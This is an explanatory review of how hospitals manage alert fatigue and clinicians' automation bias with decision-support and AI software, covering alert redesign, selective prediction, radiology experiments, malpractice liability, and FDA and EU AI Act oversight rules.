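Incident reports start with an injury or a near miss and trace it back, so they can connect errors that experiments and trials study separately. In *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, Alruwaili, Paul-Chima and Nneoma (2026) reviewed research published up to March 2024 and write that analyses of incidents have linked medication errors to poor interface design, fatigue from clicking and automation bias. One analysis in their review, based on safety reports to the US Food and Drug Administration, found that reporting systems systematically understate the role of electronic records in incidents.

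A count of such reports would not give the rate of injury. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (Ye and Bronstein, 2025) cites an estimate that staff report only 10% to 20% of medication errors. The unreported errors are probably not a random sample. A hospital will investigate when a boy has a seizure after swallowing 38½ pills, but a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis from software may never learn that it was wrong.

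The system's log can show that a warning appeared and that the doctor closed it two seconds later. But to blame harm on automation bias, investigators need to know what the doctor would have decided without the software, and her recollection may be unreliable after a patient has been hurt.

Automation bias therefore has the weakest direct evidence of injury. Mistakes like those seen in experiments probably hurt some patients in practice, but we don't know how often, and trials such as MASAI measure only the net effect of using AI.

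### Errors that decision support prevents

The harms from the software should be compared with those that occur without it. Alruwaili and colleagues cite early studies in which serious medication errors fell by 55% to 83% after hospitals introduced computerised ordering. Ye and Bronstein cite a study of more than 1,000 prescribing errors, of which 11.5% had probably harmed the patient. If software prevented half of 1,000 such errors, and those errors were as likely to cause harm as the rest, nearly 60 fewer patients would be harmed.

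That is a substantial benefit, but much of it does not come from alerts. One meta-analysis in Alruwaili and colleagues' review found that errors due to illegible handwriting and copying fell by about 54%. A computer can prevent such errors without interrupting anyone. A hospital could therefore have good reason to keep computerised ordering and still switch off many of its warnings.

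## Measures against alert fatigue and over-reliance

A hospital can easily switch off warnings, but it has to work out which ones its patients can do without. Having fewer alerts does not show that it chose well, because patients benefit only if clinicians respond better to the remaining warnings.

### Removing alerts that malfunction

The safest alerts to remove are those that appear at the wrong moment or to the wrong person. Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, looked for them at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital system. Between January and June 2023 it had about 1,500 different interruptive alerts, and eleven of them produced nearly half of all overrides. (The analysis left out alerts about drug interactions and allergies.)

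The most frequent alert prompted staff to verify the medicines a patient took at home. Pharmacists and physicians share this task, and physicians got the alert if they opened the medicine list before the pharmacist had finished. Staff took no action 299,523 of the 303,166 times it appeared (99%). Another alert prompted nurses to arrange a suicide assessment. A diagnosis of depression anywhere on the patient's problem list could trigger it, even if the patient had come in for something else.

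An alert can also start to malfunction when nobody has changed the software. At the Mayo Clinic in April 2023, warnings that a patient's isolation precautions did not match their infection rose sharply, until this alert accounted for almost a tenth of overrides. Technical reviewers found no error in its logic, but the clinic had just ended universal masking for Covid-19. The alert, originally meant for infection-control administrators, was also interrupting bedside nurses, who considered the matter outside their job. The team recommended sending it only to the administrators, without a pop-up.

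The search needed few new resources, since the team used reporting tools the hospital already had and an existing panel of more than thirty experts. Fixing the alerts can be harder, because about half of the interruptions came from alerts for regulations and compliance, which a hospital cannot simply drop. Al Wahsh and colleagues did not measure whether staff responded better to the remaining alerts or whether patients benefited.

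### Severity tiers, shortcuts and required reasons

Alerts can be redesigned without changing their medical content. In *Medication safety alert fatigue may be reduced via interaction design*, Hussain, Reynolds and Zheng (2019) compared 42 versions of medication alerts from 39 articles. Many systems sorted alerts into tiers by severity, offered shortcuts such as a button that lowers the dose, or required a reason for each override. None of these features appeared to increase the share of alerts that prescribers accepted.

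The review counted an alert as accepted only if the prescriber changed the prescription. It did not count a promise to monitor the patient, because an earlier study had found evidence of monitoring in only 36% of such cases. Even with this definition, the measured acceptance rate depends on the method. In three studies that used both methods, counting clicks inside the pop-up gave rates of 18% to 40%, while searching the patient's chart for later changes gave 41% to 66%. The chart search gave higher rates because a doctor may close an alert and then lower the dose. A hospital that counts only clicks could therefore abandon an alert that works.

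The finding on severity tiers is weak evidence that tiers fail. It compares different hospitals with different alerts, and tiers can increase acceptance of severe alerts while barely changing the overall acceptance rate. Suppose five of every 100 alerts are severe, and tiers lead doctors to accept four of those five instead of two. If doctors still accept ten of the other 95, the overall rate rises only from 12% to 14%. Hussain and colleagues also excluded studies that changed a whole alert system but reported results only for the most urgent alerts. This protected the review against selective reporting but made a benefit for severe alerts harder to detect.

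### Sending alerts to pharmacists

Matching alerts to people's roles was the only change that appeared to raise acceptance. For example, a warning about kidney function can go to a pharmacist, who contacts the prescriber if necessary. Hussain and colleagues suggest that a pharmacist can judge relevance better than the software and give the advice more tactfully.

*The evidence for the effectiveness of safety alerts*, an older review of alerts to pharmacists, reports effects on prescriptions and dispensing. In a randomised trial of alerts that compared prescriptions with laboratory results, 33% of the targeted prescriptions were inappropriate with the alerts and 49% without them. In a before-and-after study, dispensing of dangerous drug pairs fell from 21.3 to 14.7 per 10,000 prescriptions. These are better measures than alert volume, though neither shows how many patients avoided an injury.

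Moving alerts from doctors to pharmacists takes up pharmacists' time and can shift alert fatigue to them. The pharmacist in the UCSF case was already getting too many alerts.

### Fitting alerts to the ward and the patient

Many drug interaction alerts advise closer monitoring, which intensive care patients already have. *Drug–drug interactions in critically ill patients*, a German review, reports that intensive care staff override about 90% of these alerts, and that about 84% of the overrides seem appropriate. It also describes a trial with 9,887 patients in which doctors got alerts only for combinations considered high-risk in intensive care. Staff then gave 12% to 14% fewer high-risk combinations and properly monitored more of those they still gave. Patients also spent less time in intensive care.

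This trial is some of the best evidence that showing fewer alerts can change treatment. Nine Dutch units adopted the shorter list in random order, so the researchers could separate its effect from general trends better than in a simple before-and-after comparison. However, only five of the units had used interaction alerts before, so some of the improvement may have come from introducing alerts in the other four.

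Software can also use the patient's history to identify unnecessary alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) examined 101,492 drug allergy alerts at a hospital in Alabama, where prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Fewer than one in ten were for the exact drug on the patient's allergy list, and the rest were for a related drug. In 70% of the alerts the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the hospital recorded the allergy. Masud and colleagues suggest that the hospital might be able to suppress 52% to 70% of the alerts safely.

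The lower figure is easier to defend because it excludes patients who received the drug only before anyone recorded the allergy. That earlier dose may have caused the reaction. A record of a dose given after the allergy was recorded is better evidence of tolerance, but it does not show how the patient reacted. It also does not prove that a doctor considered the allergy, since prescribers overrode 98.5% of alerts about potentially life-threatening reactions.

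Prescribers at the hospital accepted only 1,074 of the alerts that year, and 718 of these were for drugs the patient had received before. Hiding every alert of this kind would have removed about two-thirds of the alerts that prescribers accepted. In some of those 718 cases, the prescriber may have avoided a harmless drug unnecessarily, but nobody has tested how many.

### Quieter displays and learned suppression

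A non-interruptive alert appears in a side panel or as an icon, so the doctor can finish what she is doing first. AI Consult's yellow level works this way. But she may never look, as often happened with Penda Health's first tool, which gave advice only on request.

Hussain and colleagues cite aviation research suggesting that pilots may respond better if alarms are delayed until a less busy moment. But a medical alert can come too late, which is why Penda decided against checking consultations only at the end.

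A more ambitious approach is to train a model on past alerts and let it hide those that doctors are likely to override. *Machine Learning Approach to Reduce Alert Fatigue* (2020) is an early study of such models, for alerts that relate medicines to diseases. Records of overrides are plentiful, but a model trained on them also learns to hide alerts that doctors were wrong to override. At the Alabama hospital, a model that predicted an override for every allergy alert would have been right 98.9% of the time, and acting on its predictions would have hidden all of those alerts. Training on experts' judgements of which overrides were appropriate would avoid this problem, but the experts would have to review thousands of charts.

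### Fewer alerts and more silent misses

Removing an alert that is never useful does not harm patients, but raising a predictive model's alert threshold removes correct alerts along with false ones. Without those correct alerts, clinicians have to identify the patients themselves.

Suppose 100 patients have a disease. At a low threshold, the software flags 90 of them, along with so many healthy people that clinicians act on only 60% of the correct flags. Clinicians also find 40% of the patients the software misses. A higher threshold reduces false alarms but flags only 75 of the 100. How many patients clinicians find at that threshold depends on how they react to the change.

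| | Found through a flag | Found without a flag | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low threshold | 54 of 90 | 4 of 10 | 58 |
| High threshold, habits unchanged | 45 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 55 |
| High threshold, clinicians act on 80% of correct flags | 60 of 75 | 10 of 25 | 70 |
| The same, but they find only 20% of unflagged patients | 60 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 65 |
| High threshold, same response to flags, but they find only 20% of unflagged patients | 45 of 75 | 5 of 25 | 50 |

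The higher threshold produces fewer false alarms. If clinicians respond by taking flags more seriously, they find more patients with the condition, even if they also become more confident that unflagged patients don't have it. They find fewer if that confidence is the only thing that changes. In this example, clinicians who find 20% of the patients the software misses would have to act on at least 71% of correct flags, up from 60%, to find at least as many patients as before.

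Good experimental evidence shows that people miss more when software gives an all-clear. Bernstein and colleagues found that radiologists missed 2.7% of a small set of lung cancers without AI, but 33.0% when a sham AI program called the same X-rays normal. An explicit "normal" may reassure people more than the absence of an alert, but Taib and colleagues found that readers also missed more cancers when the program left them unmarked.

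It is less certain that clinicians will take the remaining alerts more seriously. The Dutch trial suggests that they can, but override rates have stayed high at many hospitals after they cut their alerts. Clinicians may need months of relevant alerts before they trust them again, while the additional misses begin as soon as the threshold changes. Clinicians who have learned to assume that no alert means no problem may also not know that the software now flags fewer problems, unless someone tells them.

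Raising the referral threshold can still be right if it means finding slightly fewer patients, because it spares healthy people unnecessary tests. Choosing the threshold means weighing these two effects. A more accurate model can ease this trade-off by reducing false alarms without missing more cases, as the second version of Epic's sepsis model did. A hospital could also send the alerts that fall between the old and new thresholds to a pharmacist or nurse for daily review, if the condition can wait that long.

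### Withholding a doubtful prediction

Software can also withhold a prediction and notify the doctor that it has done so, which computer scientists call selective prediction. Simulations of this method usually assume that the doctor then decides exactly as she would have without any software.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from nine American states, who treated simulated patients based on real hospital cases. The patients had acute respiratory failure, meaning their lungs could not supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Its three common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a long-term lung disease. Each cause needs its own treatment, and a patient can have any combination of them.

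The AI scored each cause from 0 to 100. Every clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's scores. The other 134 saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of scores that the researchers had chosen to withhold. The results below cover only the treatment decisions for which the AI's score was usually wrong.

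| | No AI | Wrong AI scores shown | Scores withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Missed treatment, among patients who needed it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment, among patients who did not need it | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Withholding incorrect AI scores prevented almost all the extra unneeded treatment but none of the extra missed treatment. For every 100 patients who needed a treatment, clinicians failed to give it to 11 more when the AI deferred to them than when they worked alone. This increase was statistically significant, but the drop in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. In respiratory failure, a missed treatment may do more harm than an unnecessary one.

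The message was therefore not neutral, even though clinicians could not continue until they had confirmed that a deferring model "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians still took the message as a sign that the disease was absent. The other scores may also have drawn attention away from the missing one. If the screen shows that heart failure is likely but gives no score for pneumonia, the doctor may attribute the breathlessness to heart failure and not prescribe antibiotics.

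The unaided cases always came first, so tiredness could have affected the later ones. But simple carelessness should have increased both kinds of error, and only missed treatment increased when scores were withheld.

The researchers used the known diagnoses to choose which of the AI's 135 predictions to withhold. Only about 10% of the 28 hidden predictions were correct, compared with about 91% of those left visible. A real system would have to make this choice without the diagnosis, relying on signs of its own uncertainty, so it would show some confident mistakes and hide more correct predictions. The experiment therefore isolates how people react to a withheld prediction, but it probably overstates how accurate selective prediction would be in a hospital.

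Hiding every score for a patient whenever one is doubtful might avoid giving the doctor an incomplete picture. Jabbour and colleagues cite an experiment in wildlife conservation in which people saw either all of the AI's output or none, and withholding it reduced the harm from wrong predictions. But the doctor would also lose the correct scores. In the 23 cases with at least one withheld prediction, 41 of the AI's 69 predictions were mostly right.

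### Explaining the AI's output

An explanation is supposed to help a doctor recognise when the software is wrong. For example, a doctor can reject a result if the heat map highlights a shadow from a bone. In a 2023 trial, however, biased models made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and image explanations did not offset that harm.

In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) asked 92 radiologists to rate each breast in 15 pairs of mammogram images. The supposed AI suggestions were wrong for eight of the 30 breasts. Some radiologists got only the suggestions, some could also open a heat map, and some could open both a heat map and a chart showing how features such as shape, density and age had contributed to the suggestion. The radiologists were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was right and 28% when it was wrong. Their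 errors did not differ significantly between the groups.

The radiologists opened the heat map in 83% of the cases where they could, but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%. Longer explanations help little if few people read them. A heat map shows where the software found something, but not whether the finding is real. If the software has missed a cancer, the map may also draw attention away from it.

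The experiment could have missed a moderate benefit because its seven groups averaged only about 13 radiologists each. A senior radiologist also drew the heat maps by hand, and heat maps generated by AI may be more or less helpful. Error rates were lower with heat maps in Pesapane's experiment, but this is not conclusive evidence that they help, because the session with heat maps always came last.

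### Boxes on the image and results that stay on record

Bernstein and colleagues tested two simpler changes to how radiologists received AI results. In one session, the radiologists believed that the hospital would delete the AI's result, and in another, they believed that the result would be kept in the patient's file. In a further session, the result was also kept on file, and the program drew a box around anything it marked as abnormal. The AI's results were the same in each session, and the rates below cover only the X-rays that the AI got wrong.

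| | Cancers missed | Healthy people sent for a CT scan |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept, no box | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted, no box | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| AI result kept, with box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Radiologists missed fewer cancers when the program drew boxes on the X-rays it called abnormal than when it only labelled each X-ray normal or abnormal. The cancers in question had no boxes, because the program had called those X-rays normal. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other X-rays saved the radiologists effort, leaving more attention for the unmarked ones. But the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already read the same X-rays three times.

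When the radiologists believed that the program's result would be deleted, they sent slightly fewer healthy people for unnecessary scans. They may have been more willing to contradict the program because no record of the disagreement would remain. The difference in missed cancers could be due to chance.

All these differences are small in absolute terms. The analysis covered five radiologists, because the researchers excluded a sixth who had doubted the cover story. Four missed cancers and five readers give only 20 readings per session, so the apparent benefit of the box amounts to two or three readings. None of the changes brought the error rates close to those without AI. Deleting results would also have a serious drawback in practice, because after a missed cancer nobody could check what the program had shown.

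### Deciding before seeing the AI

A hospital can require a doctor to record her own answer before the software shows its result. This prevents her from anchoring on the AI's answer and makes her search the whole image at least once. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite research on older computer-aided detection software in which a poor program harmed mammogram readings more when its output was available from the start. In another study, radiologists who had the output from the start read faster than those without software but had lower sensitivity.

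Having doctors decide before they see the software's answer leaves a record of their first and final answers, so a hospital can later count how often the software corrected a mistake and how often it caused one. Doctors can still change a correct answer afterwards, as happened in Pesapane's experiment.

Hiding the AI's suggestion behind a button is a weaker measure than requiring radiologists to settle on their own answer first. In the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, radiologists saw the suggestion only if they asked for it, but they asked in 84% of cases and did not have to settle on an answer beforehand.

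The main drawback of requiring doctors to read every image fully before seeing the AI's result is that they cannot use it to read faster. In the MASAI trial, the AI saved work by sorting mammograms before anyone had looked at them, so requiring two radiologists to decide first would have removed most of the saving.

### Training

Telling doctors that software makes mistakes seems to have little effect. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues showed radiologists a video about the strengths of medical AI, its weaknesses, or both. Their errors did not differ significantly from those of a group that saw no video. Even after longer training, physicians in the Pakistani trial did not reliably catch the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations.

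Clinicians may learn more from using a tool than from a general warning. In the study by Jabbour and colleagues, the AI's deferrals raised the missed-treatment rate by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used clinical decision support, but by only 2 points among the 78 who had. The experienced clinicians were also older and more likely to be physicians, and the researchers did not test whether the difference was statistically significant. Still, the result fits the idea that people need to learn what it means when a particular system defers.

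A useful next experiment would randomise clinicians to practise, with feedback, on real cases that their own program had got wrong, and then test them months later. It should also measure how often they reject correct advice, because the training might only make them more suspicious of everything the program recommends.

### Checking software after an update

An update can change which patients an AI program flags, just as the scores of Google's mammography software shifted when it moved into working clinics in Britain. A hospital therefore has reason to test each new version on its own patients before relying on it.

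Counting flags can reveal a sudden rise in false alarms, but it is a poor way to notice new misses. At the rates in the Swedish example, a clinic that screens 10,000 women gets 213 flags, 64 of them for cancers. If an update makes the program miss another eight cancers, the number of flags falls to 205, a difference well within normal variation. The missed cancers may not come to light for a year or more, and by then the company may have updated the program again.

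A better check is to run the old and new versions on the same stored images from patients whose outcomes are known. If the clinic has kept images of 400 cancers and sensitivity falls from 80% to 70%, it would see 40 fewer cancers flagged before any patient is affected. Collecting those images takes years, and a small clinic would probably have to pool its images with those of other clinics.

Testing a new version of the AI on stored images evaluates only the program. A clinic also needs to know how its radiologists respond to it, for example whether they now overlook cancers they used to find on their own. To find out, the clinic would have to keep the radiologists' first readings and the AI's results, and follow up the patients whom neither flagged.

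## How liability and regulation affect deference to AI

The readings and AI results that a clinic keeps to check its software can also become evidence in a lawsuit. If a radiologist dismisses a flag and the patient turns out to have cancer, the patient's lawyer can show a jury the flag and the radiologist's report that the scan was normal. *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings with the images. It also cites a survey of breast imaging specialists in which more than 52% named fear of a lawsuit as a source of stress.

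### Why overruling a flag is risky for the doctor

Lawsuits against radiologists are mostly about missed disease. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* cites a 1995 study by Leonard Berlin in which most radiology malpractice suits in Cook County, Illinois, alleged a missed diagnosis. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 paper on Britain and Ireland, describes a similar pattern, with most claims alleging that a radiologist missed a tumour or found it late. These studies did not measure how often patients sue over unnecessary tests, but a patient whose extra scan finds nothing usually has little injury to claim for.

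This imbalance might affect decisions through the referral threshold, p* = H ÷ (H + B). Suppose a needless referral does one unit of harm (H) and a correct one brings nine units of benefit (B), so that p* is 10%. A radiologist who also worries about being sued over a missed cancer gives that risk a weight, L, and her threshold becomes H ÷ (H + B + L). If L is 1 when the software flags nothing and 5 when it leaves a flag on record, her threshold is 9% without a flag and 7% with one.

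Suppose two women each have an 8% chance of cancer, given everything the radiologist knows, including the software's output, but the software flagged only one of them. The radiologist refers the flagged woman and clears the other, although neither referral is worthwhile at a p* of 10%. Fear of lawsuits has lowered the radiologist's referral threshold for both flagged and unflagged patients, so she refers more women. It has lowered the threshold further for flagged patients, so she also defers more to the software.

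Some of that deference could help patients. In ScreenTrustCAD, radiologists at the consensus meetings gave too little weight to flags that came only from the AI, and fear of a lawsuit might have led them to recall more of the women flagged this way. But that fear encourages radiologists to follow a program's flags whether those flags are usually right or usually wrong.

### What mock jurors decided

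Michael Bernstein, who led the experiment with sham AI results on chest X-rays, has also tested how jurors might judge radiologists who disagree with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public judged two hypothetical lawsuits. One involved a radiologist who missed a brain bleed, and the other involved a radiologist who missed a chest abnormality in a patient who later died.

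Participants sided with the patient more often when the AI had found the problem the radiologist missed than when both had missed it. Bettelheim (2026), in the Axios article *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports that 72.9% sided with the patient in the brain case when the AI had flagged the bleed, and 78.7% in the chest case when it had flagged the cancer. Fewer ruled against the radiologist if they learned the AI's error rate. The error rate could matter a great deal in a real case, because most of a screening program's flags can be false.

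A second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026 with 282 participants, tested whether the order of reading affects how people judge a radiologist's liability. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes the case, in which a patient suffered irreversible brain damage after a radiologist missed a bleed that the AI had correctly flagged. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, nearly 75% found that she had breached her duty of care, compared with 53% when she had read it both before and after.

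Penn State describes the first group as almost 50% more likely to side with the patient, but these percentages make it about 40%. If half of the participants judged each version, the margin of error on the 22-point difference is about 11 points either way. The effect is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain. (The percentages in the Axios article come from the earlier experiment, published in *NEJM AI*, although the article also links to the *Nature Health* study.)

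The patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so jurors were responding to how careful the radiologist seemed. In an interview with AJMC (2026), a journal of managed care, Bernstein says that reading twice takes longer but should reduce liability when the radiologist still misses the disease. A clinic that adopts the practice for legal protection may also gain some of the clinical benefit of a first reading without AI. But if a radiologist records a cancer on her first reading and withdraws the finding when the AI flags nothing, her first note could become the strongest evidence against her.

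Hypothetical cases leave out much of a trial. Real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the verdict with each other, which could strengthen or weaken their first reaction. They may also see the scan. Berlin warned that once someone has pointed out an abnormality, jurors find it hard to believe that a trained radiologist could reasonably have missed it. The AI's flag could make this hindsight bias worse, or add little to it if the abnormality already looks obvious. The experiments also measured only jurors' opinions, so they don't show whether those opinions lead radiologists to refer more patients.

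### When a doctor rejects advice about treatment

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, tested whether the same incentive exists where experts have more influence over the verdict. American juries weigh testimony from experts hired by each side, while German courts appoint independent experts, whose opinion is often decisive. The researchers therefore surveyed German physicians as well as members of the public in both countries.

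Participants imagined a lawsuit over a woman with ovarian cancer whose condition worsened after chemotherapy. An AI system had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the advice. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that other reasonably careful doctors could have made the same decision. The table groups the average ratings by the dose the woman received.

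| | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public (1,202 people) | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German physicians (248) | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |
| German public (1,358) | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |

(The paper prints 6.07 as 60.07, an obvious slip on a seven-point scale.)

Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise that participants rated accepting standard advice as more reasonable than rejecting it, but saw no meaningful difference between accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, had found the same pattern among American adults. However, that comparison mixes the effect of following the AI with the effect of the dose, because a doctor who rejects standard advice also gives a nonstandard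 dose. Among doctors who gave the same dose, ratings were higher in all six comparisons when the AI had agreed with the doctor, and four of the differences were statistically significant.

The differences were modest, and every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants tended to find all of the decisions reasonable. The researchers also excluded nearly half of the American participants for not finishing the survey or failing attention checks. Still, the German physicians' ratings suggest that relying on medical experts instead of lay jurors would not remove the incentive to agree with AI.

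### Who answers for the software's mistakes

Experts cited by Bettelheim say there are few precedents on how AI changes malpractice liability in fields such as radiology. Lawsuits tend to follow a new technology after some delay. In Berlin's data, the first suit over ultrasound came more than ten years after its introduction, the first over CT after eight years and the first over MRI after four. According to the 2020 paper on Britain and Ireland, courts had so far seemed reluctant to hold developers of healthcare AI liable.

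The public also tends to blame the doctor. Bettelheim cites Johns Hopkins University researchers who found that people consistently considered physicians more liable than the companies that sold the AI, the health systems that adopted it or the regulators. In a European survey of radiologists cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

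In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and publish performance data. The effect on deference would depend on how the liability laws were worded. A law that protected doctors only when they followed the software would give them another reason to agree with it. Protecting a doctor who overruled a flag and recorded a sensible reason would reduce the pressure to accept every flag.

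### The American rules on decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision support software as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts software for health professionals if it meets four criteria. The software must not analyse medical images or signals such as an electrocardiogram, it must work from ordinary medical information, and it must support a professional's decision without directing it. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely primarily on the recommendation.

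FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency now interprets these criteria. The agency issued the guidance on 6 January and reissued it with a minor correction on 29 January. It replaces a 2022 version, which is transcribed in Innolitics' *FDA guidance clinical decision support software*. The agency considers automation bias in both versions but applies it differently in each.

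| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Where automation bias matters | Mainly the third criterion, and also the fourth | The fourth criterion |
| A single recommendation | Fails the third criterion | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| A risk score | Fails the third criterion | Same leniency for some scores, such as long-term heart risk, but not for risk in the next 24 hours |
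| A time-critical alarm | Device | Device |

In 2022, FDA argued that clinicians are more likely to accept software's suggestion without considering other information when it gives a single answer rather than a list of options. Its 2026 guidance drops that argument. FDA may now choose not to regulate a program that uses symptoms and laboratory results to suggest one diagnosis, if the alternatives are highly improbable and a professional reviews the suggestion. The quality of that review then matters more, because a doctor shown a wrong diagnosis that looks certain has little reason to consider others.

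Software that marks abnormalities on scans is still regulated as a device, as are alarms for sepsis or stroke. Ordinary warnings about drug interactions and allergies can remain outside device regulation if the prescriber can check the basis for them. Many of the alerts that doctors override most often therefore need no FDA review, and hospitals largely have to limit the number of these alerts themselves.

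FDA treats urgent alerts more strictly because it believes a clinician with little time cannot consider other information. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, objects that physicians make urgent decisions all the time and that FDA supports its concern with only one paper, from 2004. Better clinical evidence now exists, but it supports the general concern more clearly than the point about urgency. In the pathology experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, a countdown made participants rely more on the AI but did not make them abandon more correct answers.

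### Article 14 and the European timetable

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

The EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply to medical devices because *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in listed fields and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

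The later date applies to most medical AI. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that an AI medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale, a category that includes most diagnostic imaging and decision-support software. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves may fall outside the rules. The previous date for medical devices was August 2027, one year earlier.

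Article 14 has a set start date for medical devices, but its requirements for manufacturers may still change before then. The Omnibus lets the European Commission limit duties under the AI Act where other product laws already impose equivalent ones. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed making the medical device laws the main rules for these products, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent.

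### Is a human reviewer enough?

American and European rules both depend, with good reason, on a clinician to catch the software's mistakes. A doctor may know about symptoms or a past operation that the software has no record of, and can reject an answer that makes no sense for the patient. Someone also has to explain the decision to the patient and take responsibility for it. In the British skin cancer programme, specialist review caught a few cancers that the software had classed as benign.

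Clinicians who are able to review an output may still not review it well. The FDA recommends that developers describe a program's data, methods and test results in plain language, and warns against overloading the reader. Clinicians may not read such explanations, as Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found with their chart. Under Article 14, overseers should remain aware of automation bias, but a video about AI's weaknesses did not significantly reduce errors in the same experiment.

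Testing the software and the clinician separately can also make the combination look safer than it is. Based on the unaided readings in Taib and colleagues' mammography experiment, a regulator would expect radiologists to catch seven of every ten cancers that the program missed. With the program's output on the screen, readers caught about four, so six cancers would go undetected instead of three. The numbers would differ in ordinary screening, where cancer is much rarer, but a regulator who relied on separate tests would still overestimate how many of the program's misses radiologists would catch.

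Review can still be worthwhile, since catching four cancers is better than catching none, and the MASAI trial found that radiologists with AI can do well overall. Evidence for review should come from tests of clinicians using the software, including on cases that the software gets wrong. These tests would show how many misses and false flags a reviewer corrects when she faces no risk of a lawsuit. In a clinic, she may accept false flags that she would have rejected in the test, because she could be sued for rejecting a correct flag.
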